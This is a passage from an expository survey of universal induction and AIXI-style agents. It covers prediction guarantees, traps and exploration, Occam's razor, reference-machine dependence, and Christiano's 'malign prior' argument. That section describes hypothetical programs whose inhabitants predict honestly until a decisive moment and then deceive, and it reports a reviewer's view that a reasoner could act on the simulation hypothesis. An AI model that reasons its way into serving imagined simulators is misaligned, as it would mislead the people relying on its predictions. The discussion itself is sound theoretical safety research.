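Another approach is to assume that the statistics stay constant, but not that the process is computable. A stationary process is ergodic if the frequency of every pattern in a single stream converges, with probability 1, to that pattern's probability. The stationary ergodic processes include a coin whose bias no program can calculate, but not a process that outputs five 1s and then only 0s. There are uncountably many of them, so no mixture can give each one a positive weight.

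In 1988 Boris Ryabko described a predictor that works for all stationary processes. For each number $k$, it records how often each symbol has followed each possible block of $k$ symbols, then averages over all $k$. With binary symbols and $k = 10$, there are 1,024 blocks, and having to learn their frequencies adds at most about 6,100 bits to the total loss over a million symbols, or 0.006 bits per symbol. As the stream gets longer, the predictor has enough data to learn the frequencies for longer blocks. In a stationary process, the last $k$ symbols become almost as informative as the entire past when $k$ is large enough. The regret per step against the true measure therefore tends to zero.

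This guarantee applies only to the average error. David Bailey in 1976 and Ryabko in 1988 proved that for every predictor, there is a stationary ergodic process on which its errors at individual steps do not converge to zero.

A climber on an endless ladder shows why. Each rung has a permanent label, A or B. At each step a coin decides whether the climber goes up one rung or falls to the bottom, and the learner sees F after a fall or the new rung's label after a climb. If the climber starts on a random rung with suitable probabilities, the process is stationary and ergodic. When the climber first reaches a new highest rung, the learner may know that the next symbol is F with probability 1/2. But it has never seen the label of the rung above, so it cannot tell whether the other possible symbol is A or B. Whatever probabilities it assigns, at least one of the two labels would make one of them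 wrong by 1/4 or more. The climber keeps reaching new heights, though only about 20 times in the first million steps. The average error can tend to zero, but for each learner there is a labelling on which large errors recur forever. If a program can compute the labels, the universal mixture eventually predicts them.

Donald Ornstein proved in 1978 that working backwards is easier. If the learner keeps predicting the same position in the sequence while reading further into the past before it, its estimate converges to the right probability.

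*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) is Steve Hanneke's search for the weakest assumption that allows learning. In one of his settings, the learner receives an input at each step, predicts the value that an unknown function assigns to it, and then sees the true value. The learner succeeds if its average error tends to zero whatever the function is. Hanneke proved that this is possible only if, however we divide the possible inputs into a countable list of regions, the fraction of steps that enter a region for the first time tends to zero. Otherwise we could choose the function's value on each region by coin flip, and the learner would have to guess on a fraction of steps that doesn't tend to zero. In 2022 Moïse Blanchard proved that this condition is also sufficient when errors have a maximum size, and that one learning rule, a variant of copying the most similar past case, works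 for every input process that meets it.

The function has to stay the same, but the inputs need not be stationary. Adding the time to each input, so that the changing rule becomes a function of time, doesn't remove this requirement, because every input would then be new and the condition would fail.

### Traps and recoverability

An agent's mistake, unlike a predictor's, can change what happens next, but in some problems it does little lasting harm. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends the method of halving time to an agent that chooses among slot machines whose payout rates change abruptly. The agent's predictions have a similar regret bound, and if it picks a bad machine, it can pick another at the next step.

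An environment may also contain a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer get good rewards. Leike takes an example from Hutter in which an agent faces two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 0 forever and the right door to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the doors are reversed. The agent cannot see which environment it is in.

An agent's regret after $m$ steps is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. If the agent opens the left door with probability $q$, its regret is $qm$ in the first environment and $(1-q)m$ in the second, so its regret is at least $m/2$ in one of them. This failure comes from the set of worlds, not the agent's prior. Both environments are simple and computable, and a different prior only changes which one the agent does badly in.

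To rule this out, Leike assumes recoverability. Let an agent follow any policy $\pi$, however bad, until step $t$, and then switch to the best policy $\pi^*$. The environment $\mu$ is recoverable if the value it has lost compared with following $\pi^*$ from the start tends to zero as $t$ grows:

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0.$$

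Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\mu$ is the best value achievable from there.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount as well as on the world. Suppose an agent can always get back from a mistake, but the return takes ten steps without reward. With the geometric discount $\gamma = 0.9$, those ten steps account for 65% of the value of the whole future, however old the agent is, so the environment is not recoverable. If the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the ten steps matter less over time, and the environment can be recoverable.

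### When asymptotically optimal policies exist

Researchers who want to allow traps can use a weaker standard than low regret. One such standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires a policy's value to approach the best value achievable from the agent's current position. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard, because every action there earns 0. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

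Asymptotic optimality has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires the gap between the policy's value and the best possible value to tend to zero. The weak version requires only the average of this gap over time to tend to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

No deterministic policy achieves the strong version in all deterministic computable environments if the discount is computable. The proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "downs", since each run lowers its value. Let $T$ be a step after which it makes no more of these runs. A second environment is identical, except that a long enough run of "downs" after step $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it sees the same data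 in both environments, and its value in the second is at least 1/4 below the optimum. The second environment's law is fixed and computable, but for this agent the unlocking rule is like a change in the world that it never notices because it has stopped exploring.

The weak version is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy acts as if it were in the first environment on a numbered list that fits the data. At each step $t$, it has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. The bursts become long enough to find any reward that requires a sequence of actions, but they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. No program can carry out this policy, and a diagonal argument like the one about AIXI shows that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

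No deterministic policy is weakly optimal for a far-sighted agent with the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. Under this discount, half the value of the future at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so a hidden reward can be worth unlocking even if that takes $t$ steps of "down". The agent may miss such rewards if it stops testing for them, but continued testing takes up so much of its life that it lowers its average performance.

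Random choices remove some of these limits. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, although the expected loss from exploring at any one step tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea to construct an agent called Inq. If Inq does not become more far-sighted over time, it is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. It considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to gain more information. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so it explores less and less.

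Leike proves a related result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero in every environment of the class. If the true environment is recoverable and the discount meets mild conditions, the agent's regret per step tends to zero too.

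AIXI has no such guarantee. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. In some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring because it estimates that its current behavior is good enough.

### Why such agents try fatal actions

Suppose one of the two doors safely gives a reward of 1/2 each time and lets the agent choose again, while the other leads to a reward of either 0 forever or 1 forever. An agent that never opens the second door gets 1/2 less than it could have at every step if that door leads to 1, but an agent that opens it is trapped if it leads to 0. Leike credits Toby Ord with the general statement that "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

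Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger statement. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event at some point or reach a state in which it has no recurring opportunity to cause it.

Suppose the agent meets some recognizable situation again and again but tries a certain course of action there only finitely many times, say seven. Its data can never rule out a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, so a strongly optimal agent has to make the eighth try and, by the same argument, the ninth. It must try every course of action infinitely often. If each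 try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 tries, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the tries continue.

If the agent is not destroyed, it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had this ability, but they argue that a person or an autopilot could lose it only by losing most other abilities as well. Their argument less clearly applies to an agent that has made its surroundings safe, though such an agent would also satisfy the theorem.

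A practical objection is that nobody needs an agent to be optimal in a world where the eighth leap off a cliff leads to paradise. The proof depends on including such worlds, because asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class, however little weight it has. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he never found out.

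A Bayesian agent does use the weights, and Cohen and colleagues give an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that step never comes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying action 1 once at the start and then keeping to the better action has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking action 0, so the agent should explore. If it first tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the reward will ever come falls to 1/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops exploring, and it never discovers the reward if it becomes available at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world, but whether a given agent stops too early or too late depends on its prior.

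## The simplicity prior

Solomonoff induction and AIXI assign a prior weight of $2^{-K}$ to a law with a $K$-bit description. This makes complicated laws slower to learn, but not impossible.

### How long a complicated law takes to learn

Suppose a deterministic law with a 1,000-bit description produces the data, and the main alternative is a fair coin with a 10-bit description. The initial odds favour the coin by $2^{990}$ to 1. The coin gives each observed symbol a probability of 1/2, while the true law gives each a probability of 1, so every symbol halves those odds. The odds are even after 990 symbols, and ten symbols later they favour the true law by about 1,000 to 1. A law with a million-bit description would need about a million symbols to overtake the coin.

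The delay is longer when a simple law is nearly right. Suppose a simple law predicts 999 out of every 1,000 symbols, and a law that takes 1,000 more bits to describe also predicts the exceptions. A hypothesis that adds random errors to the simple law, at a rate of one in 1,000 symbols, loses only 0.0114 bits per symbol, so the complicated law needs about 88,000 symbols to overtake it. But the learner makes only about 88 mistakes in that time.

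The learner converges whatever the order of the weights, because the proof requires only that the true law have a weight above zero. If the two weights in the first example were swapped, the learner would find the 1,000-bit law almost at once, but it might lose up to 1,000 bits instead of 10 on data from a fair coin.

But no prior over infinitely many laws can keep giving more weight to more complicated laws indefinitely. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most 1,000 laws can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and beyond some length every description gets less than that. The same argument works for any other threshold, so every such prior gives tiny weights to all sufficiently long descriptions. This is a very weak preference for simplicity, since a prior could still give longer descriptions more weight up to a length of a million bits.

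### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some people follow it only for convenience, but others believe that preferring simplicity makes us more likely to find the truth. Solomonoff and Hutter present universal induction as a formal version of the razor. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, conclude from Solomonoff's convergence theorem that compression is "almost always the best strategy" for prediction.

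*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out a two-step argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. First, the predictors we get by feeding coin flips to a universal machine assign higher probability to continuations that make the data more compressible, and so simpler. Second, these predictors converge to the truth whenever a computable law generates the data.

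Sterkenburg then rewrites both steps using Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's 2013 proof that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing weights. Since these predictors are mixtures over the lower semicomputable semimeasures, the first step describes predictors that assume the data come from such a semimeasure, and the second shows that they are reliable if that assumption is true. The conclusion is that a predictor succeeds when its assumption is true. The same holds for every Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses, even a list of only grue hypotheses, because a mixture dominates every hypothesis on its list as long as all the weights are positive.

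The universal mixtures can even be written without any preference for short programs. Sterkenburg notes that the random bits fed to the machine need not come from a fair coin. If the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of about 0.12, while a program of ten 0s, though half as long, has a probability of one in ten billion. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields the same class of predictors as the fair one.

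A defender can reply that the weights $2^{-K}$ have an advantage of their own. For any other weighting $v$ that a program can compute, there is a constant $c_v$ such that every hypothesis $\nu$ satisfies

$$K(\nu) \le -\log_2 v(\nu) + c_v.$$

A learner that uses $2^{-K}$ instead of $v$ therefore raises its regret bound by at most $c_v$ bits, whichever law is true. This is the dominance argument again, applied to weightings instead of laws, and the constant can be large. If $v$ gives weight 1/2 to a law that takes a million bits to describe, the program for $v$ must include that law, so $c_v$ is about a million. The simplicity weights lose less than $v$ if the true law is short, but may lose far more if the true law is the million-bit one. Whether they are the better choice depends on whether the world is simple, which is what the razor's defenders wanted to show.

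A preference for simplicity also rules out very few predictors. Any predictor that gives a string the probability $p$ corresponds to a code that describes the string in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so it gives higher probability to strings that are shorter in that code. Advice to prefer simplicity therefore has no content until someone specifies the code, which for Kolmogorov complexity means choosing a reference machine.

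This dispute also affects explanations of why neural networks generalize well. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, set the parameters of fully connected networks at random and recorded which Boolean functions (rules that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one output) the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ measures complexity with the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, and changing the distribution of the random parameters made little difference. The researchers saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and proposed exploring its optimality results further. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting but doubts that the universal prior helps to explain the networks' success. Lempel–Ziv compression is one computable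 code among many, and a predictor based on it lacks the universal mixture's guarantee. An explanation would have to show why this particular bias suits the data that people give to networks.

### Fewest changes of mind

Justifying a preference for simplicity without assuming a simple world requires showing that the preference helps even when the truth is complicated. Kelly claims to do this in *A close shave with realism*, using formal learning theory. He argues that to converge to the truth efficiently, with as few errors or changes of mind as possible, a learner must prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, even if that theory misleads the learner in the short run. He compares the simplest theories to a straight highway and the others to back roads that reach the same town after more turns.

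In 1999 Oliver Schulte applied this standard to the grue problem, in which emeralds are either all green or green up to some point and blue afterwards. One learner answers "green" until it sees a blue emerald. Another starts with "grue(3)", which predicts two green emeralds and then blue ones, and switches to "green" if the third emerald is green. Both always settle on the right answer eventually, but the first changes its answer at most once, while the second may change it twice.

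| The emeralds are | Changes if the learner starts with "green" | Changes if it starts with "grue(3)" |
|---|---|---|
| all green | 0 | 1 |
| grue(3) | 1 | 0 |
| grue(10) | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |

The result does not depend on the number 3. Suppose a learner answers with any grue hypothesis while every emerald so far has been green. An adversary can keep showing it green emeralds until it switches to "green". The learner must switch eventually, because otherwise it would be wrong if all emeralds are green. The adversary then shows a blue emerald, which forces a second change. A learner that tries nine grue hypotheses before "green" can be made to change its mind ten times. So a learner can guarantee at most one change only if it never answers "grue" while every emerald so far has been green. It may answer "green" or wait.

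The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a measure of simplicity from this kind of problem:

1. Give rank 0 to every hypothesis that finitely many observations would establish if it were true.
2. Remove those hypotheses, and give rank 1 to every hypothesis that observations could now establish.
3. Continue in this way until no hypothesis is left or no more can be removed.

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. Each grue hypothesis has rank 0, because the first blue emerald establishes it. Once these are removed, "green" is the only hypothesis left, so it has rank 1. If the emeralds could change colour twice, the hypotheses with two changes would have rank 0, those with one change rank 1, and "green" rank 2.

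A learner can solve a problem with at most $n$ changes of mind exactly when this procedure removes every hypothesis and the highest rank is $n$. A learner achieves the best possible number of changes only if every hypothesis it adopts is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data and it keeps that hypothesis until the data contradict it.

These ranks, like solvability, do not depend on vocabulary. They also make fewer distinctions than Kolmogorov complexity, since all grue hypotheses have rank 0, whereas the universal mixture gives them different weights.

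Particle physics provides a more realistic example. A conservation law explains why physicists never observe certain reactions, and the learner has to find laws that allow the observed reactions and exclude the others. The learner that changes its mind the fewest times always adopts the laws that exclude as many unobserved reactions as possible. With $n$ known particles, it changes its mind at most $n$ times, and the Standard Model has around 200 particles according to the encyclopedia. When Schulte applied this method to the available data, the resulting laws made the same predictions as the laws physicists had adopted, which include the conservation of charge and baryon number.

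### Objections to the efficiency argument

The table shows that a learner that starts with "grue(3)" does better if that hypothesis is true. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that Kelly compares only worst cases and makes no claim about the expected number of changes. Computing that number would require probabilities for the possible worlds, which Kelly's argument was meant to do without.

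Fitzpatrick's main objection concerns the use of theories in practice. Engineers judge an aircraft safe by the accepted theory of aerodynamics. A grue-like variant of that theory fits the same evidence but predicts that these aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If simplicity is our only reason for rejecting the variant, then whatever justifies preferring the simpler theory must also justify boarding the plane. Expecting fewer changes of mind on the way to the truth gives the passengers no reason to expect a safe flight.

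Kelly could answer that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency is the most we can hope for. Fitzpatrick replies that an account of scientific method is inadequate if it cannot support any confidence in predictions. The universal mixture assigns a probability to tomorrow's flight, but that probability depends on prior weights, which Kelly wanted to avoid.

The result also depends on which changes of mind we count. Konstantin Genin and Kelly argue that the most harmful change is from a true answer to a false one. A learner that moves from "grue(2)" to "grue(3)" and then to "green" makes no such change if all emeralds are green, because its first two answers were both false. By this standard, unnatural learners can do as well as natural ones on the grue problem, as long as they never give up "green" while it still fits. The bold learner still does better on the raven problem.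 A learner that starts with "some raven is not black" must switch to "all ravens are black" if it keeps seeing black ones. If a white raven then appears, the learner has given up a true answer for a false one and has to return to it.

For statistical hypotheses, Genin proposed in 2018 to count drops in the chance of a correct answer as the sample grows. For example, a test might have a 90% chance of recognizing an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Common statistical methods have such drops, but Genin showed that in many problems a method can keep them below any chosen size. He also proved a version of the simplicity result for this standard. *Occam's Razor*, an online notebook entry, calls some of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in Kelly's theorems less than compelling but expects this can be fixed.

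### The argument that the simplicity prior is malign

The loss bounds limit how much a predictor can lose by using a simplicity prior, but they do not identify which short programs will have the most weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some of the most influential programs may contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops this argument and collects objections to it.

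Suppose we use the universal mixture to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard. This second program may be shorter, because the early universe may be easier to describe than a room with a person in it. It takes vastly longer to run, but the mixture's weights don't depend on running time. A third program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. If the laws of that universe are simple enough, this program may be the shortest.

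The argument needs five premises.

1. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life develops.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that their universe has a short description. They realize that a program could read its output from a simple place in that universe, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, and that whatever they write there will influence people elsewhere who use a simplicity prior.
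3. They want this influence, for example to gain resources in other universes, and they have enough computing power to predict other people's data.
4. They predict our data correctly until we face a decision that matters to them, and then they make the prediction that serves their aims.
5. Until that moment, their programs have at least a substantial share of the weight compared with the plain physical law.

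*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* includes a story in which a civilization spreads through its universe and discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of its physics. If the machine uses two symbols, its table of rules can be written in fewer than 300 bits.

The regret bound limits the harm to a predictor. Suppose the inhabitants' program has a million times the weight of the plain law, and at the decisive moment it rules out the symbol that then arrives. The mixture loses about 20 bits on that symbol, the program's weight drops to zero, and the plain law dominates the mixture. All such deceptions together can add no more to the mixture's loss than the length of the plain law's description. But an agent may already have acted on the false prediction, and if the action led into a trap, the correction comes too late. The inhabitants could also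 predict disaster from an action that would be good. The agent would then never try the action, so it would never observe that the prediction was false.

### How much weight the inhabitants could gain

The fifth premise compares two weights. Let $p$ be the weight of the plain law, including the directions for finding our data in the universe it describes. The inhabitants' program needs $L$ bits for their universe and its output channel. They do not know which data we will see, so they have to divide their output among many possible streams. Suppose they ignore every stream that offers no useful influence, and that the remaining ones make up a fraction $f$ of the total prior weight. If they cover these in proportion to their weights, our stream gets a share of $p/f$. Their program then outweighs the plain law if

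$$2^{-L}\,\frac{p}{f} > p, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \log_2 \frac{1}{f} > L.$$

Xu estimates $L$ from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. In a suitable programming language, the rules take about four to six bytes. An 8-by-8 starting pattern takes eight bytes and the output channel perhaps two, for a total of around 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes. Their inhabitants can target people whose reference machine gives the inhabitants' universe an especially short description, which favours the low end of that range.

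The estimates of $f$ are much less certain. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable reference machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to manipulate. Together these save the inhabitants only 30 to 40 bits, which is too little to offset the complexity of a 128-bit universe. But the inhabitants can also ignore streams that do not come from anyone using a simplicity prior, and most streams are of this kind. Xu suggests that it takes at least a megabyte of raw data to show that someone is using this prior, with this machine, for an important decision. If compression left only a thousandth of that, the saving would be about 8,000 bits, which matches even the highest estimate of $L$. The fifth premise therefore depends mainly on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

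### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for $N$ symbols and then start to deceive without encoding $N$. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe choose the moment themselves by working out when a deception would be useful. This responds to the objection that specifying $N$ takes extra bits, so an honest program should always outweigh a deceptive one.

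Another objection is that the inhabitants cannot control the simplest output channels. The simplest way to read a cell in the Game of Life is to start at the first step, long before anybody exists to influence it. But the plain law has a similar problem, since it too must specify where and when our data begin. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, so a program can start reading after an enormous delay without becoming much longer.

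The inhabitants' computing power is limited even though the prior puts no limit on running time. They live inside a program, so they cannot calculate the universal mixture and have to guess who uses it and how. Simulating other universes may also take more computation than the influence is worth to them. Xu replies that they could run the simulations once and use the results to influence many universes, and that some civilizations may have far more computing power than others. Xu suggests a possible defence, which is to make our choice of reference machine depend on precise historical details. The inhabitants would then need more computation, because they would have to simulate our history accurately to find out which machine we use. This defence may fail if history takes little computation to simulate or if civilizations cooperate.

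Civilizations with opposite aims wouldn't necessarily cancel each other out. The weights fall exponentially with description length, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. Even if 100 civilizations had equal influence, each could intervene with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the gains on average, without having to fight the others.

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the forum's debate, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. In one, Charlie Steiner concluded in 2022 that the prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal". In another, David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that Christiano's argument is a special case of a simpler one about simulations. If advanced civilizations run many simulations of agents that face important decisions, an agent in that position has reason to think it is in a simulation, whatever prior it uses, and may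 try to please the simulators. This argument doesn't depend on output channels or program lengths, but it works only if simulated agents are common. Under the universal prior, a single simulation could be enough if its program were short.

A reviewer of Xu's post also thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain why it sees the world from one particular position, and "simulators chose this position" may be a shorter explanation than any physical description of where it is. One commenter replied that people would never act on such abstract reasoning, and that a machine could stop and ask for help when its aims conflict. The reviewer answered that the machine would either stop constantly or, if it tolerated small doubts, act on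 the simulation hypothesis, which it would consider overwhelmingly likely. Xu reports that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the prior implicit in neural networks.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before but keeps many reservations. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. Solomonoff induction ignores this, because it does not favor hypotheses in which an agent or computer in the world is running it. Wyeth thinks the inhabitants may be able to exploit this mistake. A commenter on the post remained unconvinced because nobody has turned the hostile universe into a formal counterexample, and expected any attempt to do so to fail. The commenter added that a robot in our universe could only run an approximation of Solomonoff induction, to which the argument may or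 may not apply.

One such approximation is the speed prior, which penalizes a program for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. A universe that needs $2^{100}$ steps before its inhabitants can start predicting would incur a penalty of 100 bits, perhaps enough for the plain law to outweigh it. But Evan Hubinger argues that even very fast programs may be malign. The fastest way to do a task may be to search for a method and then use it, and the search may take longer if it accepts only fast methods. A prior that favours speed could therefore favour a program whose search finds a slower method with aims of its own.

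## Dependence on the reference machine

A law that has a short program on one reference machine may need a long one on another, so the simplicity weights $2^{-K}$ depend on which machine we choose. A theorem limits the extra loss that a different choice can cause for a predictor, but no such limit exists for an agent that acts.

### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Because $U$ can simulate every machine, some string $c$ makes it behave exactly like $V$ on whatever comes next, so that $U(cp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Such a string is a compiler, and we take the shortest one. The invariance theorem states that, for every string $x$,

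$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |c|.$$

To prove it, take the shortest program $p$ that makes $V$ print $x$. The program $cp$ makes $U$ print $x$ and has $|c| + K_V(x)$ bits, so the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ is no longer than that. Exchanging the two machines gives a bound in the other direction. The two complexities of $x$ therefore differ by at most the length of the longer compiler, whatever $x$ is.

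A similar bound holds for predictions. If we feed coin flips to $U$, they begin with $c$ with probability $2^{-|c|}$, in which case $U$ then prints what $V$ would print from random bits. The mixture $M_U$ therefore dominates $M_V$, giving every string at least $2^{-|c|}$ times the probability that $M_V$ gives it, so $M_U$ loses at most $|c|$ bits more than $M_V$ on any stream. With a 1,000-bit compiler, changing the machine adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss and about 1,400 to Leike's bound on the number of wrong guesses.

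### How much the constant can hide

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an extreme example. If $s$ is a string of a million coin tosses, its shortest program on an ordinary machine almost certainly has about a million bits. A second machine could print $s$ when its program is a single 0 and, when the program begins with a 1, run the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is universal, and it makes every other string at most one bit more complex. But the complexity of $s$ falls from about a million bits to one, and the probability that random bits produce it rises from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to more than 1/2.

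We can make a simple string complex just as easily. If a program starts with 1, a third machine runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the program, but prints nothing if the output would be 0000. If the program starts with a million 0s, the third machine runs the ordinary machine on the rest without restriction, and this is the only way to get 0000. The third machine is also universal, and 0000 is a million bits more complex on it than on the ordinary machine.

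The invariance theorem holds in both cases because the constant is about a million. Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero, but if we choose the second machine after seeing the sequence, the difference can be as large as we like.

Predictions depend on the machine in the same way. The earlier learner that has seen 11111, with weights of 1/4 for "always 1", 1/64 for "five 1s, then 0s" and 1/2 for a fair coin, gives another 1 a probability of 0.92. On a machine that makes "five 1s, then 0s" the simpler law, the first two weights may be swapped, and the probability falls to 0.08. The learner will correct this mistake after seeing the sixth symbol, and the total loss from all such mistakes cannot exceed the length of the compiler. But the theorem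 puts no limit on how late they can occur.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal induction reply that the choice of reference machine matters less as data accumulate. Any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their predictions converge with probability 1. Critics also object that nobody can compute a universal mixture, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these two replies conflict.

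A usable approximation has to be a computable probability measure. For any such measure, Putnam's construction produces a computable stream to which the measure assigns probability zero. Another approximation may assign positive probability to that stream and probability zero to a different one. Neither approximation then dominates the other, and nothing guarantees that they will converge.

In a simple case, the first predictor treats the data as flips of a fair coin. If ties go to 0, Putnam's construction yields a stream of only 0s. The second predictor gives half its weight to "only 0s" and half to the coin. After ten 0s, the second predictor is 99.9% certain that the 0s will continue for ever, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. Further 0s widen the gap. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that a predictor that gives positive probability to something another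 rules out must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

A serious approximation of the universal mixture would include the hypothesis "only 0s", so two such approximations would disagree about more contrived streams. Neth shows that they can disagree forever, but doesn't show that they usually do.

We could accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. Their predictions would converge, but each approximation rules out some computable stream, so all of them would have to rule out that stream. They would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and universal induction was supposed to need no such assumption.

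A referee of Neth's paper suggested that somebody could avoid the dilemma by holding the uncomputable mixture as their real prior and using approximations only to calculate and report it. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear whether anyone could hold an uncomputable one. Agreeing on one reference machine would not remove the problem either, because there are many ways to approximate a single mixture. The dilemma is a problem for Bayesians who want one prior for everybody, but not for those who regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions.

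### The search for a natural machine

The machine that stores a million coin flips seems contrived, and Müller tried to express this mathematically. That machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore proposed that a machine is natural if other machines can imitate it easily.

This idea leads to a random walk over machines. After a machine reads the first bit of its program, it processes the remaining bits as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. A coin flip decides the bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, in which case the walk takes that bit. The walk leaves the contrived machine for the ordinary one at its first step and then has almost no chance of returning soon. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at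 each machine, we could use these shares as weights and average over all machines to get a probability for each string that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

Müller proved that no stable shares exist. The proof uses an endless series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. Machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, turns into the ordinary machine if all of them are 0, and otherwise turns into $M_{i+1}$. A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has a chance of

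$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \dots \approx 0.29$$

of following the series for ever. Because the walk can wander off in this way, the share of time it spends at any given machine tends to zero.

Müller's second proof explains the failure better. Renaming all outputs by a computable rule, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, leaves the set of all universal machines unchanged, so a string and its new name must have the same probability. But such rules can turn one string into infinitely many others. If all of these had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, so each must have probability zero. The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines, such as one in which a certain code word resets every machine to the same fixed one. But renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another equally suitable set that gives different probabilities.

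Renaming corresponds to a choice that scientists face. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, we have to write the state as a string, and we may list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this freedom. The conclusion depends on all encodings being equally good. We could avoid it if we had a reason to prefer one encoding, but that reason would have to come from outside the theory of computation.

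### A prior that keeps an agent to one policy

A badly chosen reference machine adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can permanently ruin the performance of an agent like AIXI.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments. Now define a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

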